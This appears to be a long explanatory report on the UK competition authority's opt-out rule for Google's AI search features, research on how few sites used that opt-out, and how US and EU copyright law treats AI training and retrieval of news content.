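The duty to supply data could matter more, because a publisher can't sensibly decide whether to leave without knowing what it would lose. Google must report a site's impressions (how often links to it appear in AI features), clicks and click-through rate separately from those for ordinary search. It can combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers asked for these to be separate, but Google argued that separate figures would be too volatile to be useful.

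The CMA also wanted publishers to be able to judge the quality of clicks, so Google must indicate whether a visit came from an AI feature or from the rest of Search. Publishers can then follow those readers on their own sites. The CMA chose this over asking Google for a quality score because it thought publishers would trust their own measurements more. A newspaper could test Liz Reid's claim about bounce clicks by comparing how long the two groups of readers stay and how many subscribe.

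### Bargaining power and a "fair exchange of value"

The CMA expected the rule to help publishers keep the traffic they need to make money and to strengthen their position in negotiations with Google. In its decision, it described the benefits as potentially very large but hard to state precisely, and it did not forecast how many visits publishers would regain. Google said the CMA had overestimated how much of news publishers' traffic comes from its search engine. The CMA answered that the benefits it hadn't counted would outweigh any such error, and gathered no further evidence on the point.

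Publishers now lose little by refusing to let Google's AI use their pages, so Google may have to offer them something in return. The CMA used this point to answer the concern that refusals could make Google's AI worse, saying that Google could pay for content.

The argument is strongest for a large publisher, or for one with information that Google can't find elsewhere. Several respondents doubted that publishers could realistically leave when AI Overviews are so prominent. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen compared the proposal to the EU's copyright directive, which gave publishers a right to refuse or charge, and said unequal bargaining power had undermined the directive. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? wanted the CMA to speed up work on fair terms, including payment. Which? (2026) had supported the January proposals as "important first steps".

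The CMA left payment for later, saying it would, "if needed", bring forward further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value between Google and publishers". That possibility matters because on 19 May, two weeks before the decision, Google had announced changes that put more AI, including agents, into Search. The CMA says the rule applies to those changes, and it will watch visits, clicks and any deals between Google and publishers to judge whether the rule is enough.

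### The government's separate work on copyright

While the CMA worked on its rule for Google, the UK government was separately considering whether AI developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. In December 2024 it proposed an exception that would let them train without permission unless the owner had opted out. Newspapers, musicians and authors fought the plan, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. In June the CMA still described the government's work as "separate and ongoing".

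A copyright rule would apply to every AI developer, while the CMA's rule binds only Google. Google complained that this could put it "under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals", and the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, warned of two tiers of rights. The CMA replied that it was addressing problems arising from Google's position in search, which its rivals don't share.

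Some publishers wanted Google to ask permission first, arguing that they had let it crawl their pages only to list and link to them. The CMA kept to an opt-out instead. A law that covered only training, however strict, would still let Google retrieve and summarise pages.

### Compliance by early December 2026

On the day of the decision, before the rule required it to, Google began testing its Search Console switch. It said in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it would not use a site's choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. Its first reports on AI features showed impressions but not clicks. On 31 August it began offering both the switch and the reports worldwide, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*, although the UK rule required neither outside the UK.

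Publishers held off testing Google's AI opt-out because they lacked click data. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the site Trusted Reviews, according to *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary of Digiday's reporting. On 2 November, Google still had nothing to announce about adding more data, according to *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026).

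On 1 December, two days before the deadline, Google began adding clicks and click-through rates for sites worldwide. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) also lists groups of related searches and a site's share of AI impressions. Google said privacy prevented it from showing individual searches. The duty on click quality requires individual visits to be identifiable, but all three additions are totals in Search Console and would not identify them.

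When Google announced the data, it said that half of the sites that get daily impressions in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. The other half therefore have an equal or lower rate there. The comparison also leaves out people who read the AI answer and then ignored the site's ordinary link.

In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) checked a group of sites that he says isn't a fair sample of the web. Impressions in Search's AI features rose on all of them, but click-through rates fell on most. He also points out that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced. In the lawn-weeds example, Search Console would show about 13 clicks a month from AI answers, but not the roughly 130 visits that the site lost because the answers appeared.

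The new data can still help a site decide whether to opt out, because its clicks from AI features are the most it directly risks losing. However, Wilson-Beales cites a report that sites that opt out could lose their place in Top Stories, a box of news headlines that sometimes appears inside an AI Overview. Google has not confirmed this. The rule protects a site's display outside AI features, so it may not protect a headline inside one.

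On the duty to explain, *Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google has published documents on how its AI search picks pages. The control for single pages is not due until March 2027.

The CMA will judge all this largely from Google's own reports, which are due every six months in the first year and then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. Publishers asked for an independent audit at the start. The CMA chose not to require one, but it can commission an outside expert if it has concerns. Google must publish at least a summary of each report, and the full version sent to the CMA must include data on how many publishers use each control.

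## What websites did when Google let them leave AI Overviews

On 31 August 2026, Google let every website leave AI Overviews while keeping its ordinary search listing. Publishers had complained for at least a year that they had no such choice. Meng Liu, of Washington University in St. Louis, looked for sites that had left in the first eleven weeks and found almost none.

### What the setting removes and what it leaves

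The setting is in Search Console and resulted from the UK order. Every site is included by default. If an owner excludes a site, Google stops linking to it and grounding answers in its pages in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, the feed of articles Google suggests without a search. The exclusion always covers all three.

A site that opts out keeps its ranking in ordinary search results and its place in the ordinary Discover feed. Google can still train on its pages unless the owner also blocks Google-Extended. According to PPC Land's account of the help page, Google may also keep using the pages to help its systems understand the language of searches and of the web. Google warns owners that AI answers may still contain material similar to theirs, because the answers can draw on other sites.

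A site owner can apply the setting to a whole domain, a subdomain or a directory, and smaller sections inherit the choice unless the owner sets them differently. Google says an exclusion takes one or two days to take effect. It began honouring exclusions for some UK owners on 17 June, before it opened the setting to everyone.

### How to spot a site that has left

Only a site's owner can see which option the site has chosen, so Liu used Google's results pages to infer which sites had left. A site that has left should still rank among the ordinary results but never appear among the sources of an overview.

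The main data come from DataForSEO, a company that archives the US results page for each search term every six to ten weeks. For each of 129,057 terms, Liu used the last two pages archived before 31 August and the first one after. Every page had an overview that listed its sources. Liu recorded which sites ranked in the top ten on each page and whether the overview cited them, which it did 44 percent of the time.

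Liu then divided the sites by their robots.txt files. Of the roughly 22,000 that blocked at least one AI crawler, 14,638 blocked Google-Extended and 7,251 blocked only others, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Another 180,446 blocked none. If sites had stayed in AI Overviews because they feared losing search traffic, those blocking AI crawlers should have been the most likely to leave once that fear was gone, since they had already refused AI companies where they could do so without losing search traffic.

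Liu acknowledges that blocking a training crawler is an imperfect sign of wanting to leave AI Overviews. A publisher may object to training, which sends it no readers, and still welcome a citation. Many sites that blocked a training crawler had also just accepted Cloudflare's ready-made list.

### Eleven weeks of citations

For the first week, Liu used records from a second company, Serpstat, which stores the dates of each site's 50 most recent citations in AI Overviews. A popular site is cited 50 times in a day or two, so if it left, its latest citation would date from the day it left. The records end on 7 September, and of the 14,871 blockers with 50 stored citations, more than 99.5 percent had one dated 6 September or later.

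The results pages go up to 19 November. Liu calculated the share of sites that ranked in the top ten at least once in a given period but were never cited. Small sites often go uncited by chance, so Liu separated sites by how many pages they ranked on.

| Share of sites with no citation | 22 June to 26 July | 27 July to 30 August | 31 August to 4 October | 5 October to 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
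| Block Google-Extended, rank on 1 page | 63.7% | 61.6% | 61.7% | 61.5% |
| Block Google-Extended, rank on 20 or more | 1.3% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Block no AI crawler, rank on 1 page | 58.5% | 56.9% | 58.3% | 57.6% |
| Block no AI crawler, rank on 20 or more | 2.3% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

If many sites had left AI Overviews, the last two columns would have risen, but neither showed a lasting increase. The 2.4 percent in September was eight sites, six of which had citations again by November.

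Liu also followed 423 large blockers individually. By November, only Reuters had dropped to zero citations in AI Overviews. Before 31 August, Overviews had cited Reuters on 37 percent of the results pages where it ranked, and in September they cited it on 50 percent. Between 2 and 19 November, it ranked on 108 pages and got no citations, although its listings kept their snippets. This is consistent with Reuters using the new setting, but Reuters hasn't said whether it did. The drop could have other causes, since another site in the study fell to zero citations in the weeks before the setting opened to everyone and later recovered.

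Penske Media and Chegg, which had sued Google over AI Overviews, both stayed in them. Before the change, Overviews cited Penske's sites on 38 percent of the results pages where those sites ranked. That share was 43 percent in October and November. Chegg's share went from 31 to 35 percent.

### The estimate for the typical site

Raw shares can hide a small number of exits because the mix of search terms changes from month to month. Liu therefore also followed each site on the same search term before and after 31 August, using a difference-in-differences design to compare Google-Extended blockers with sites that blocked nothing. Among sites seen in both periods, the citation rate fell from 45.0 to 44.4 percent for blockers and from 50.3 to 48.1 percent for non-blockers. The blockers' rate therefore fell by 1.6 percentage points less.

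The full version adjusts for more:

cited = page + site on that search term + rank + β1 × (blocks Google-Extended, after 31 August) + β2 × (blocks only other AI crawlers, after 31 August)

The page term controls for anything Google changed about a particular overview. The next term controls for whatever makes a site a regular source for a particular search, and the rank term controls for changes in the site's rank in the results. β1 and β2 then measure how the two groups of blockers changed relative to sites that blocked nothing. Both would be negative if blockers left AI Overviews.

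Liu estimated β1 at +1.10 percentage points (standard error 0.33), so the true figure is probably between about 0.5 and 1.7. Overviews had cited these sites about 43 percent of the time, so if 3 percent of them had left, the estimate should have dropped by about 1.3 points. For sites that blocked other crawlers, the estimate was +0.55 (standard error 0.41), which can't be distinguished from no change.

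The rise for Google-Extended blockers may not mean much, because they were already gaining slightly on other sites before 31 August. When Liu assumed that this trend would have continued, the estimate fell to +0.30, with a plausible range of -0.86 to +1.46. At the bottom of that range, about 2 percent of the blockers would have left. Because the method compares two groups, it would also miss exits equally common in both.

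### Why the largest sites reversed the result

The +1.10 figure comes from a calculation that limits how much any one domain can count. Without that limit, the ten largest sites supply 26 percent of the observations, and the estimate for Google-Extended blockers becomes -2.60 points, which would suggest that some of them had left AI Overviews.

Amazon, Reddit and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, account for nearly all of this. Without them the figure is -0.23, which is indistinguishable from zero. Liu tracked these sites on search terms captured before the change, in the first week after it, and in November. Amazon's citation rate fell from 60 to 25 percent, then rose to 37 percent. Reddit's fell from 51 to 43 percent, then rose to 52 percent.

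If any of the three had withdrawn its whole site, its rate would have fallen to zero and stayed there. Rates for similar sites also fell at the same time, whether or not they blocked Google-Extended. eBay and Home Depot dropped as far as Amazon, and Quora and Medium dropped at least as far as Reddit. Liu concludes that in September Google probably changed how it chose sources. One of the three could still have withheld a section of its site, which is most plausible for Amazon because its rate did not fully recover.

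### Is eleven weeks long enough?

Liu cautions that the study covers only the short run and relies on citations rather than direct data on the opt-out setting. It could miss a site that left for two weeks between captures and then returned.

Owners have been slow to use earlier controls too. Liu checked old copies of robots.txt for 87 much-cited sites that block Google-Extended today. Between 20 and 28 percent had added the block within 30 days of Google-Extended's launch, and 29 to 33 percent within 120 days. If the new setting spreads at that pace, three to five times as many sites could eventually leave as had left by mid-November. That would still be a small share, since probably no more than 1.3 percent of the large blockers Liu followed individually had left by November, even counting Reuters.

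These results suggest that the search penalty was not what kept most sites in AI Overviews, though those sites may still be unhappy with the arrangement. This bears on the third claim in the case against Google, that its condition kept sites there that would otherwise have left.

### Zyppy's four weeks outside

Only one website owner has publicly confirmed leaving. Zyppy, a company that advises websites on search rankings, opted its own site out on 1 September and back in on 29 September. Shepard (2026) reports in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* that the site had appeared in Google's AI features 500 to 1,000 times a day and stopped appearing within an hour of opting out. It still ranked first for some searches, but the overview above the results did not link to it. After the site opted back in, its appearances returned almost as quickly.

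Zyppy's exit also appears in Liu's data. Shortly before Zyppy left, AI Overviews cited it on 6 of the 10 results pages where it ranked in the top ten. While it was out, they cited it on none of 7 such pages. This is the only direct check of Liu's assumption about how an exit appears in the data.

Google did not yet report clicks from AI features, so Shepard estimated them by comparing the site's total search clicks when it was in AI features and when it was out. He estimated that the site got 0.9 clicks per 100 appearances in AI features, against 0.4 per 100 for its search listings overall. AI features supplied about 10 percent of the site's appearances and about 21 percent of its search clicks. The site's ordinary listings also got about 2.3 percent more clicks when an overview cited it, which Shepard calls a "halo effect". The clicks from AI features and the extra clicks on ordinary listings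 together made up 23 percent of the site's search clicks.

Most sites can expect to lose less than Zyppy did, because Zyppy had worked to win citations and its business is helping sites appear in search. The numbers are also small. At 0.9 per 100, the site was getting five to nine clicks a day from AI features, so an ordinary good or bad week could change the result a lot. The trial also ran in September, when Google seems to have been changing which sources it chose. Shepard warns readers not to assume the figures apply elsewhere.

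### Staying, leaving and leaving together

Agarwal and Sen's experiment allows a rougher estimate for an average site. People clicked through to outside sites 0.38 times per search with an overview and 0.61 times without one. Over 1,000 searches that show an overview, a site that gets 5 percent of those clicks would get 19 if it stays and about 30 if the overview disappears for everyone.

The site's 19 clicks include clicks on its citations. Agarwal and Sen estimate that citations account for about 8 percent of all clicks, which would be about 1.5 of the 19. If only this site withdrew, it would keep about 17.5 clicks.

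Agarwal and Sen don't say whether the 8 percent refers to all searches or only to those with an overview. If it refers to all searches, citations would supply about a quarter of the clicks where an overview appears, and the site would fall to about 14 clicks by leaving. The Pew panel suggests a smaller loss. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, people clicked a cited source in about 1 percent of visits to pages with overviews, so leaving would lose this site about half a click. Under each estimate, the site loses some clicks and gains none if it is the only one to leave.

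Suppose now that twenty such sites share all the clicks equally, and that when one leaves, the overview cites the others in its place.

| What the twenty sites do | Clicks for a site that leaves | Clicks for a site that stays |
|---|---|---|
| All stay | None leaves | 19 |
| One leaves | 17.5 | 19.1 |
| Ten leave, and the overview survives | 17.5 | 20.5 |
| Enough leave that Google drops the overview | 30.5 | 30.5 |

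All twenty sites would be better off in the last row, but none has a reason to leave first. Each site that leaves passes a few clicks to those that remain. If the overview disappears, the sites that stayed gain as much as those that left, without taking the risk. Economists call this a collective action problem. Leaving makes sense for a single site only if its exit makes Google drop the overview, and nobody outside Google knows how many exits that would take. On a subject like lawn weeds, it could take a great many. Overviews also draw on sites beyond the first page of ordinary results, so Google has plenty of substitutes.

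The sums at stake for one site are small. For every 1,000 searches with an overview, a site that leaves on its own gives up 1.5 clicks, worth three cents at $20 per thousand visits. If sites left together, it would gain 11.5 clicks, worth 23 cents. A publisher with another reason to leave, such as the hope of selling a licence, could easily afford to.

### Why publishers hesitated

Throughout the period Liu studied, publishers had no click data for Google's AI features. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* quotes Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, as saying, "There's not enough data." He added that Reuters would probably run tests. Abu-Fadel reports that Chris Dicker of Candr Media expected the data to arrive just before Black Friday, when publishers that earn money from shopping articles are reluctant to experiment.

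News publishers also worry about Top Stories, the row of headlines that Google sometimes puts inside an AI Overview. John Shehata, who runs NewzDash, a company that tracks news sites' visibility in Google, thinks a site that leaves AI Overviews will probably lose its place in the embedded row too. NewzDash found the row inside an overview in 15.5 percent of the US trending-news results that had Top Stories, and in 17.46 percent of those in the UK. When it was there, Google did not show the separate row.

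Google hasn't confirmed that leaving AI Overviews also removes a site from the Top Stories rows inside them. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* reports that Google's help page doesn't cover ordinary features that appear inside AI ones. NewzDash hasn't published its sample size. If a news site gets 20,000 visits a month from Top Stories and 15.5 percent of them come through embedded rows, leaving would put 3,100 visits at risk. That is more than the roughly 2,100 citation clicks that the example site with 84,200 monthly visits would give up.

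Having a single switch for all the AI features also discourages publishers from opting out, particularly because many now depend on Discover for visits. The setting removes only the AI features from Discover, but Dicker fears that Google could later extend the switch to the whole feed. Liu suggests that if sites withhold individual pages once Google allows it, the lack of that option today would explain some of the low take-up.

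The default also matters because an owner has to learn that the setting exists and then change it in Search Console. Cloudflare made it easy for its customers to block Google-Extended, but it can't do the same for a setting inside each owner's Google account. Stuart Forrest, formerly of Bauer Media, told Digiday that an opt-in system would force Google to persuade publishers to take part. He expects Google to cite low use of the setting as proof that publishers are happy. Will Hayter of the CMA thinks the argument over defaults is overblown and says Google could in principle comply with either system.

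Google is giving publishers more reasons to stay in AI Overviews. It has added more links inside AI answers and lets people choose preferred sources, which then appear more prominently there. David Buttle, who founded a publishers' coalition on AI standards, believes Google wants to send just enough readers for publishers to keep supplying content without payment. Google has also reportedly threatened to exclude sites that opt out of AI Overviews from its paid pilot deals (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*).

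### The case that an opt-out cannot restore traffic

Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies had predicted that publishers would not use an opt-out. Cohen is a researcher at Oxford, and Davies is a doctoral student in competition law at University College London who worked at Google until 2022. Davies summarises their argument in *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help*, published by Wolters Kluwer.

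Cohen and Davies think regulators have focused on the wrong harm, because AI Overviews do more damage by keeping readers on Google's page than by using articles without payment. An earlier EU case about Google's shopping service established that other companies compete with Google for the traffic on its results page. Publishers can't compete with an overview for those readers because Google displays their work further down and less attractively. Giving each publisher a right to leave doesn't change that, since Google can still put an overview above the link. A publisher that leaves is also at a disadvantage to rivals that stay and are cited.

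They also see new risks. If a news agency withholds an article but a newspaper that bought it does not, an overview could credit the newspaper instead of the agency. If publishers of one political leaning left more often than others, the answers could become slanted. And an opt-out without payment might make Google's free use of everyone else's work look legitimate. The first two risks depend on many publishers leaving, while the third grows when publishers stay.

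Cohen and Davies discuss two more drastic alternatives. Google could pay licence fees, though the two point out that publishers would then depend on Google for money and still not get their readers back. Competition authorities could also investigate whether AI Overviews in their current form are fair competition, and restrict them with an interim order in the meantime. Only restricting overviews resembles Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which clicks returned because the overview disappeared.

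### What the right to leave could still be worth

The argument about traffic is convincing, and Liu's results so far agree with the prediction. But the right to leave can be valuable to publishers even if they never use it. Liu points out that publishers used to lose so much search traffic by leaving that they could not credibly threaten to withhold pages. The new setting makes that threat credible, and the CMA expects its rule to strengthen publishers' bargaining power.

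Threatening to leave AI Overviews gives a publisher more bargaining power when its pages are harder to replace. Google can easily replace a page on clover, but if a local paper withholds the only report of a council meeting, the overview may have no information about it. Publishers like that might get paid without ever leaving. Liu can't test this because prices and deals are mostly private.

Sites that are easy to replace could benefit from leaving together, because losing twenty gardening sites would make Google's answers worse than losing one. This would be easiest where a few publishers supply most of the material, such as news from one region or coverage of a specialist trade. The publishers would need to trust each other not to stay in AI Overviews and collect the citations. They would also need legal advice, because competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to withhold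 supply as a cartel.

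## Copyright law in the United States and the European Union

Chegg and Penske failed to persuade a US judge that Google had broken antitrust law, but publishers can also turn to copyright. An AI company has to copy a page to train on it and copy it again to retrieve it for an answer. The copyright owner can forbid that copying unless an exception applies. US judges rely on a broad exception called fair use, while EU law has a specific one for automated analysis of text. Under both, AI companies have so far defended training more successfully than retrieval. But neither system protects a publisher's traffic itself, so an AI answer can take many of a site's readers without infringing copyright.

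### Fair use and harm to the market

Fair use lets people copy protected work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. US judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. A use is more likely to qualify as fair if it is transformative, meaning it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original.

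Suppose an AI company copies a local newspaper's report of a council meeting. The same four factors can point in different directions depending on what the company does with the copy:

| Factor | Training on the report | Grounding an answer in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn patterns of language from millions of texts | To tell someone what happened at the meeting, which is also the report's purpose |
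| Nature of the work | Mostly factual, which helps the company | Mostly factual, which helps the company |
| Amount taken | All of it, though the model rarely reproduces any | All of it, and parts may reappear in the answer |
| Effect on the market | One report makes almost no difference to the model | The answer may replace a reading of the report |

Under the fourth factor, judges count lost income only when the new use takes the place of what copyright protects in the original. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books and show snippets of them in search results. The judges accepted that a snippet could cost an author a sale, for example when a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio finds the year in a snippet and no longer needs the biography. That kind of loss generally doesn't count, because copyright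 doesn't protect facts.

Click rates can still matter when a company has copied a publisher's own words. In 2013 a New York judge ruled against Meltwater, a news-monitoring service that sent paying customers excerpts from Associated Press stories. The customers almost never clicked through to the full stories, and the judge took this as a sign that the excerpts were replacing the stories.

### The 2025 rulings on training

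The first major ruling on fair use in an AI case came in February 2025, when Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross Intelligence's defence. Ross had used material from Thomson Reuters' legal database to build a search engine for lawyers, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom* (2025) reported. The search engine was not generative, and it competed directly with the service whose material Ross had copied.

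Two California judges sided with the makers of generative models that June. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train the company's Claude models. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use. He compared the authors' fear of competition with a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more rival books. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work, and Alsup said that would have been a different case. He refused to excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle the piracy claims. According to Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, the judge first sent the settlement back for changes. He gave it preliminary approval in September 2025.

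Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's ruling. He also found for the AI company, but mainly because the authors had brought too little evidence. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, a theory known as market dilution, and he criticised Alsup for dismissing this harm. The authors lost because they had made only a "half-hearted argument" for the theory, a phrase quoted in Mealey's *Judge Finds For Meta On Fair Use, DMCA In AI Copyright Suit* (2025). According to JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library*, a separate claim survived, which alleged that Meta had passed pirated books on to other people while downloading them.

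Chhabria suggested that dilution would be worse for some kinds of writing, such as news, than for others. A newspaper could therefore argue that a chatbot trained on its archive now answers questions that readers used to bring to its site. But it would have to show that training caused the loss. The experiments on AI Overviews would help little, because they measured grounded answers.

Both judges refused to count the licence fees that authors might have charged for training as market harm. If those fees counted, any unpaid use would be harmful simply because the owner wanted to be paid.

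A ruling on news articles may come from New York, where federal judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of copyright suits against OpenAI. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, OpenAI asked him for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in the news publishers' cases. OpenAI argues that pretraining, the main stage of training, is fair use.

### The Copyright Office on retrieval

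The US Copyright Office compared training and retrieval in *Generative AI Training*, the part of its report on AI that it released in pre-publication form in May 2025. It concluded that training would sometimes be fair use and sometimes not, and it accepted market dilution as a form of harm. It was more sceptical about retrieval, and considered a system that retrieves news articles to summarise or shorten them less likely to be transformative than one that provides links.

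The Copyright Office advises Congress, and judges don't have to follow it, but its distinction fits the fourth fair use factor well. A search engine that copies an article to list it helps people find the article. If the engine also uses that copy to write a summary above the link, the summary may satisfy people who would otherwise have read the article.

### What a summary may lawfully take

Copyright does not cover facts or ideas, and the US statute also excludes procedures and methods. The owner of the gardening site owns the wording and, to some extent, the choice and order of the material, but not the advice to mow high and feed the lawn in spring. An AI Overview that gives the same advice in new words takes nothing protected, even if no one then visits the page.

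Sites that answer practical questions are among the most exposed to AI Overviews, and copyright protects little of what makes their pages useful.

A summary can infringe copyright if it follows the original too closely. Two New York judges have reached different results on different summaries. In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over short bullet-point summaries of its articles, finding that they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

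In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, more than a dozen publishers, including The Atlantic and the Guardian, sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, over what they call "substitutive summaries". Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claim in November 2025 because some of Cohere's summaries went well beyond reciting facts and followed the articles' organisation and style closely enough for the publishers to have a plausible case. Her ruling did not decide who was right, and Cohere could still argue fair use.

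Fair use is the larger unsettled question. By early 2026, courts had ruled on motions to dismiss in three cases about AI summaries, with mixed results, but none had decided whether a summary that resembles an article might still be fair use. Tech Policy Press' *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* argues that it might, because these tools automate and transform the whole process of searching rather than only shortening articles. That argument is reasonable for an answer that compares twenty sources, but weaker when someone asks for a summary of one named article.

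### The Perplexity suits

Suits about grounding have focused on Perplexity, whose main product answers questions from pages it retrieves. Perplexity used to advertise that users could "skip the click". It dropped the line after Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, sued in October 2024, according to a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*.

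Dow Jones alleges that Perplexity copies its articles into the index it searches and copies them again in its answers. The claim about the index could matter more for traffic. An answer that states only facts in new words does not infringe copyright, but Perplexity still had to copy the article to produce that answer. If a court ruled that this earlier copying was not fair use, a publisher could refuse to let Perplexity base answers on its articles, however the answers were worded.

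Perplexity replies that courts have long accepted copying to build a searchable database. *Authors Guild v. Google* partly supports this argument, but in that case Google's copies helped people find books, and its snippets showed too little of a book to replace it.

Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused in August 2025 to dismiss the Dow Jones case or move it to California. She was deciding only where the case belonged. In April 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of user-activity logs, according to Moreno's *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs* (2026). The logs might show how often people who read an answer went on to the article, which would be direct evidence on the fourth fair use factor. Both sides had until October 19, 2026 to finish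 exchanging expert evidence, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026* (2026), so a ruling on fair use was not likely before then.

The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity in December 2025. In April 2026, Perplexity asked the court to dismiss their claims that its answers directly infringe their copyrights. It argued that the newspapers had failed to identify infringing answers for "nearly every asserted copyright", according to MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026). It also argued that the Supreme Court's recent decision in *Cox v. Sony* ruled out holding it liable for others' infringement.

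Perplexity's first objection points to a practical difficulty for any publisher. A system writes each answer for one user, and the publisher usually never sees it. To prove copying, the publisher has to find or produce infringing answers article by article. Lawful answers also reduce visits to its site.

### The EU exception for text and data mining

The EU has no general fair use defence. Its 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market instead includes an exception for text and data mining, meaning any automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right to do so. For material on the web, the owner makes this reservation in machine-readable form.

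This reservation is the legal basis for opting out of training in the EU. A robots.txt rule against a training crawler is only a request in most of the world, but in the EU it can remove the AI company's permission to copy.

It is less clear whether the exception covers grounding. Searching pages for relevant passages could count as automated analysis that generates information, but Article 4 allows only copying. Publishers have a separate right to decide whether their work is made available to the public, and a chatbot may infringe it by showing users recognisable parts of an article. The exception could therefore cover the copy a company keeps for analysis but not the answer shown to the user.

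### Like Company v. Google

The first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, began with an article on balatonkornyeke.hu. Like Company runs the site, which offers free, ad-funded news about Lake Balaton in Hungary. The July 2023 article said that a singer called Kozsó hoped to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that a user later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. The summary described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

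Like Company sued Google over the use of its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. It relied not on ordinary copyright but on Article 15 of the 2019 directive, which gives press publishers a right over the online use of their publications for two years. The right does not cover links, very short extracts or hobby blogs, so the gardening site would have to rely on ordinary copyright. In April 2025, a Hungarian court referred two questions about training and two about Gemini's answers to the EU Court of Justice.

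On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, proposed how it should reply. The judges then began deliberating and have not yet ruled. They don't have to follow his advice, though the court often does (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*).

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) sets out the publishers' two complaints, that chatbot companies take their articles without permission or payment and that the resulting summaries may replace the articles and reduce the publishers' revenue. Szpunar advised the court to leave the training questions unanswered because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of them. He still gave the provisional view that the exception for text and data mining generally allows training, with limits that include a ban on copying from obviously illegal sources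 such as pirate libraries.

He considered retrieval to be an online use, and so within the publishers' right. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, describes two ways in which a chatbot could infringe that right:

- It reaches the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round effective technical measures such as a paywall.
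- Its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

The company behind the chatbot would be responsible if such copying was inherent in its business or if it had not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

Under the second test, an answer that leaves readers no longer needing the article infringes only if it also reuses the article's recognisable expression. A summary that gives only the facts is lawful even if no reader goes on to visit the article. Szpunar reasons that the right protects publishers' investment in their publications and doesn't give them a monopoly over the news. Paraphrasing is not a complete defence, according to Rijo, so a chatbot that retells an article point by point in slightly different words could still infringe. An AI Overview that combines facts from several sites is much less likely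 to infringe.

Like Company's own example probably fails both tests, because the site had no paywall and an answer full of invented details is very unlikely to have reproduced the article's expression. Google's answer may still have kept a user from visiting the site, since someone who trusts a false summary has as little reason to click as someone who reads an accurate one.

Rijo also reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers agree to chatbot use by leaving their articles open to everyone. His other test may still give open sites little protection. Both paywalls and measures against scraping count, but it is uncertain whether a line in robots.txt would be "effective", because a crawler can ignore it.

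### Where each use takes place

Training and retrieval also raise different questions about whose law applies. Andres Guadamuz points out in TechnoLlama's *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* that copying works to train a model may be lawful in the country where the training took place but not in another. Because a grounded answer may draw only on the live web, he concludes that courts should analyse training and retrieval separately.

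A rule on AI answers is easier to enforce than a rule on training. A European court may struggle to apply EU copyright law to training that took place in the United States, but Gemini shows its answers to readers in Hungary wherever it was trained.

### A "strong bargaining position"

Szpunar thought his approach was fair partly because publishers could block scraping and sue over close copying. He wrote that this left them in a "strong bargaining position" with chatbot companies, which need press articles to answer questions about the news.

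Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disputes this. He counted 34 places where Szpunar made an assumption about the market, 18 of them without a source. Szpunar's opinion acknowledges that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may hurt its display in search. Google can use another publisher's article instead. Schrepel adds that Szpunar mentioned neither the competition authorities that have studied the market nor the European Commission's open investigation of Google.

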